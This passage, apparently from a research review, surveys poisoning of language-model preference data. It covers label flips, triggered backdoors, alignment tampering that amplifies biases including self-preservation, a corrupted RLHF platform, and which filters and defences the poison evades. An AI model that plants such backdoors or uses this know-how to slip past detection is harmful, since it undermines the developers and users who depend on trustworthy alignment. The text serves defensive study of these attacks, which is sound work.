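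### Poison that passes the filters

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on their poisoned data. Most of the poison passed the filters, even though they had chosen it at random or for its strength, not to avoid detection.

The first filter looks for items that stand out in the model's last layer. In image classifiers, a backdoor often separates poisoned items from clean ones in that layer, but the researchers saw no such separation in language models, even when 5% of the data was poisoned. The second filter groups the comparisons by their gradients, meaning the direction in which each would change the model. The groups that were mostly poison contained only one to five items, so deleting them would hardly weaken the attack.

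The third removes the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss. It missed most of the poison, however the researchers had selected it. Removing the comparisons with the lowest loss did better against poison chosen by the score that best predicted its influence, catching about 60% of it. Triggered comparisons probably have low loss because they all teach the same simple rule, which a model quickly learns to fit. But the low-loss filter failed against poison chosen at random or by its gradients.

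Even when the low-loss filter catches 60% of the poisoned comparisons, most of what it removes may be clean. If it also removed 10% of the data, then with 5% of the data poisoned, 30% of the removed comparisons were poisoned. If it caught the same share with 0.5% poisoned, the rate at which this attack began to work, only 3% of the removed comparisons would be poisoned.

Two of the findings favour the defender. Without a trigger, an attacker had to poison about 25% of the data to make the model harmful in general, even when choosing which comparisons to poison, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider that impractical. The most effective comparisons to poison also differed from model to model. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with either, so an attacker who doesn't know the developer's model would choose less well. But attacks with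 narrower aims need much less poisoned data. Wu and colleagues promoted one response by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

### How few flips are enough

Published poisoning rates are upper estimates of what an attack needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can often get a similar result with fewer flipped labels. The argument applies to a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features. The labels affect such a model only through one weighted sum per feature. When there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of flipped labels can produce the same sums and therefore the same reward model, so an attacker can choose a smaller set.

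They started from Wang and colleagues' length attack with 5% of the labels flipped, reduced the number of flips and tuned three language models with DPO. The table gives the average increase in answer length over a model trained on clean labels:

| Dataset and model | Original attack | Reduced attack | Fewer flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
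| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

The savings were larger on HH-RLHF, but the attack also lost some of its effect there. For Phi-3.5-mini it lost half, too much for the savings to be worthwhile. No savings were possible on a third dataset, which had only 3,820 comparisons, fewer than the number of features. The theory also implies that reward models with more features are harder to attack.

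A developer who sets a threshold from published attacks, such as the largest number of flips to guard against, may therefore set it too high. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a lower bound that is safer to rely on, since no attack can succeed with fewer flips, and certificates that no attack with K flips can succeed. But the bound and the certificates apply only to log-linear policies and to one specified target at a time, and a developer rarely knows the attacker's target.

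### When honest annotators prefer the biased answer

The attacks described so far all leave some wrong labels in the data, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes one that leaves none. It works through the policy that writes the responses. If the policy's biased answers are also its best ones, honest annotators will choose them for their quality, and the reward model can't separate quality from bias using the labels alone.

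Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, the preferred response mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in 0.12%. With human annotators, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

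The share of responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-N selection with N = 16. Best-of-N selection also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, claims that one sex is superior, and a tendency towards self-preservation.

The annotators label every pair honestly, so a label filter has no false labels to find. Splitting the data by annotator doesn't help either, because models trained on separate shards would all learn the same preference. A reference reward model may also fail. When Hahm and colleagues selected responses using external reward models without the bias, the share of biased responses still rose as N grew, because those responses were better.

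The most promising method is to compare versions of a response that differ only in the suspected content. In pairs of responses with similar content, the tampered reward model scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time. A developer could run this test on any word that becomes much more common during tuning, as "AI" did here. The test would be harder to run on propaganda, which has no single word to remove.

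An attacker also can't remove the difference in quality without losing the effect, because tuning didn't amplify the bias when the biased and unbiased responses were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues propose a detector that looks for good biased answers paired with poor unbiased ones. They report that mitigation is still unsolved, since specialised reward models and repeated rounds of RLHF either left the bias in place or made the responses worse.

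This attacker must control the starting policy, or at least the data used to fine-tune it. That is plausible when a developer builds on a model downloaded from someone else.

### When the training software is corrupt

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attacker who controls the software that trains the reward model. Many developers use open-source packages for this, and one such package, TRL, has more than eight million downloads. The attacker's software includes a classifier that recognises comparisons on a chosen subject and swaps their labels before training begins. If the developer's data don't cover the subject, the software leaves the labels unchanged, so a trial run on other data would look normal.

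The researchers imagined a developer trying to reduce hate speech. They trained two small reward models and swapped between a quarter and all of the relevant labels:

| Relevant labels swapped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The drop reaches seven points for one model and about three for the other. A developer who has only the poisoned result has nothing to compare it with, and may attribute it to noisy labels.

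An ensemble gives no protection here, because the same software trains every member. The software can swap labels in every shard, whether the developer splits the data randomly or by annotator, and it could also corrupt a reference reward model trained on the same platform. Entezami and Naseh didn't test ensembles, but the proof behind shard voting covers only a limited number of altered items, and this attacker can alter every item on a subject. The developer needs a check that doesn't pass through the platform, such as training one reward model with separate software or comparing the labels the trainer loaded with those in the original files.

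### What the defences have withstood

Splitting the data by source provably defends against attackers confined to few enough shards, but nobody has reported testing it against a real attack on reward models. It also can't help when honest labellers favour biased answers.

Baumgärtner and colleagues' runs with a clean reward model provide some experimental support for using trusted reference data. Alignment tampering can defeat a reference model, although comparing edited responses may still work. The reference model also needs trusted data about the poisoned subject, which a developer might not think to collect.

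Collecting several labels per comparison gives less protection than expected. Kusaka and colleagues simulated between one and ten labels for each comparison and found that the share of labels the attacker had to flip hardly changed. Extra labels therefore make little difference to an attacker who controls a fixed share of them, though they reduce the influence of one who controls a fixed number. The reward model was trained on all the labels, so the result doesn't cover taking a majority vote before training.

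A different use of extra annotators could be more effective against triggers. In Anthropic's data, the same person wrote the prompt and labelled the responses, so Rando and Tramèr's attacker could pair a trigger with a false label. They point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the responses. An honest second annotator would then mark the harmful response as worse, even if the prompt contained the trigger. They didn't test this either.

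The method that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026 drops the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage. Because it doesn't try to recognise poison, knowing how it works gives an attacker less to exploit. Suppose S is the combined potential damage of the dropped comparisons, δ is the potential damage of the worst one it keeps, and N is the size of the dataset. Then no set of up to K flips can shift the average training gradient, compared with ordinary DPO on clean data, by more than

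$$\frac{K\delta + S}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the loss of honest data, and the second covers flips among the comparisons that remain. The bound holds even for an attacker who avoids the dropped comparisons on purpose. It applies only to log-linear policies, and K must be at least the true number of flips.

The bound doesn't show that dropping comparisons is better than doing nothing. By the same reasoning, K flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, which is a smaller bound. The method improves on ordinary DPO only if the dropped comparisons resemble the rest, so that losing them does little harm. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods, and they use experiments to compare them.

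The main experiments flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a rate the paper calls a severe stress test. They measured the KL divergence between each policy and one trained on clean labels. When the flips targeted the comparisons that could do the most damage, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO and 0.018 when the top K comparisons were dropped. But the defender used the correct K, so the method should have dropped every flipped comparison.

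A more demanding attack, from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, steers the policy towards a chosen target. Dropping comparisons helped much less against this attack. Combined with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, it reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. At lower flip rates, where most of the attacks described here operate, the error from the defence can exceed the damage from the attack.

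### Why a fixed attack gives an upper estimate

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the poison from one published attack. An attacker who knows the detector can still use that attack, but can also use any other that achieves the same goal. The best choice for the attacker is therefore caught at most 95% of the time. If A is the set of attacks that reach the goal and a₀ is the published one, then

$$\min_{a \in A} \text{detection rate}(a) \;\le\; \text{detection rate}(a_0)$$

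Zhong and Raghunathan's method caught nearly every prompt with an unusual secret word but missed most prompts with common trigger words, even though nobody had designed the common-word backdoor to evade it.

Only attacks that still work belong in A, and evading the detector can make an attack weaker or harder to carry out. A trigger that never appears in tuning may not reach the policy, and removing the difference in quality from alignment tampering also removes its effect. A detector that forces the attacker to use ten times as much poison is therefore useful even if it can be evaded, but someone has to attempt the evasion to measure how much harder it makes the attack.

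A proof errs in the opposite direction, because it covers every attack within its limits and real attackers may do much worse than it allows. The true performance of a defence lies between its guarantee and its result against a fixed attack. For most of the signals, one or both of these are missing:

| Signal | Best result against a fixed attack | Result against an adaptive attacker | Guarantee |
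| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of shard models | Ghitu and Wicker: average attack success fell from about 25% to 1.8%; detection not measured | No test found | With 20 unanimous models, up to 9 altered comparisons can't change the vote |
| Disagreement between shard reward models | No test found | No test found | None |
| Filters on labels and loss | Pathmanathan and colleagues: about 60% of one kind of poison caught, with 5% of the data poisoned | No test found | None |
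| Gap from a reference reward model | Baumgärtner and colleagues: clean model picked few target responses early in tuning; no detection rate | No test found; in Hahm and colleagues' tampering runs, unbiased reward models also amplified the bias | None |
| Reward curve and word counts during tuning | No test found | No test found | None |
| Directions in the tuned model's weights | Zhong and Raghunathan: 99.74% of triggered prompts flagged, with 0.70% false alarms | No test found | Limits false alarms only |
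| Dropping comparisons by potential damage | Yang and colleagues: distance from the clean policy fell from 0.155 to 0.018, with 30% of labels flipped | No test found | Limits the shift from up to K flips, for log-linear policies |
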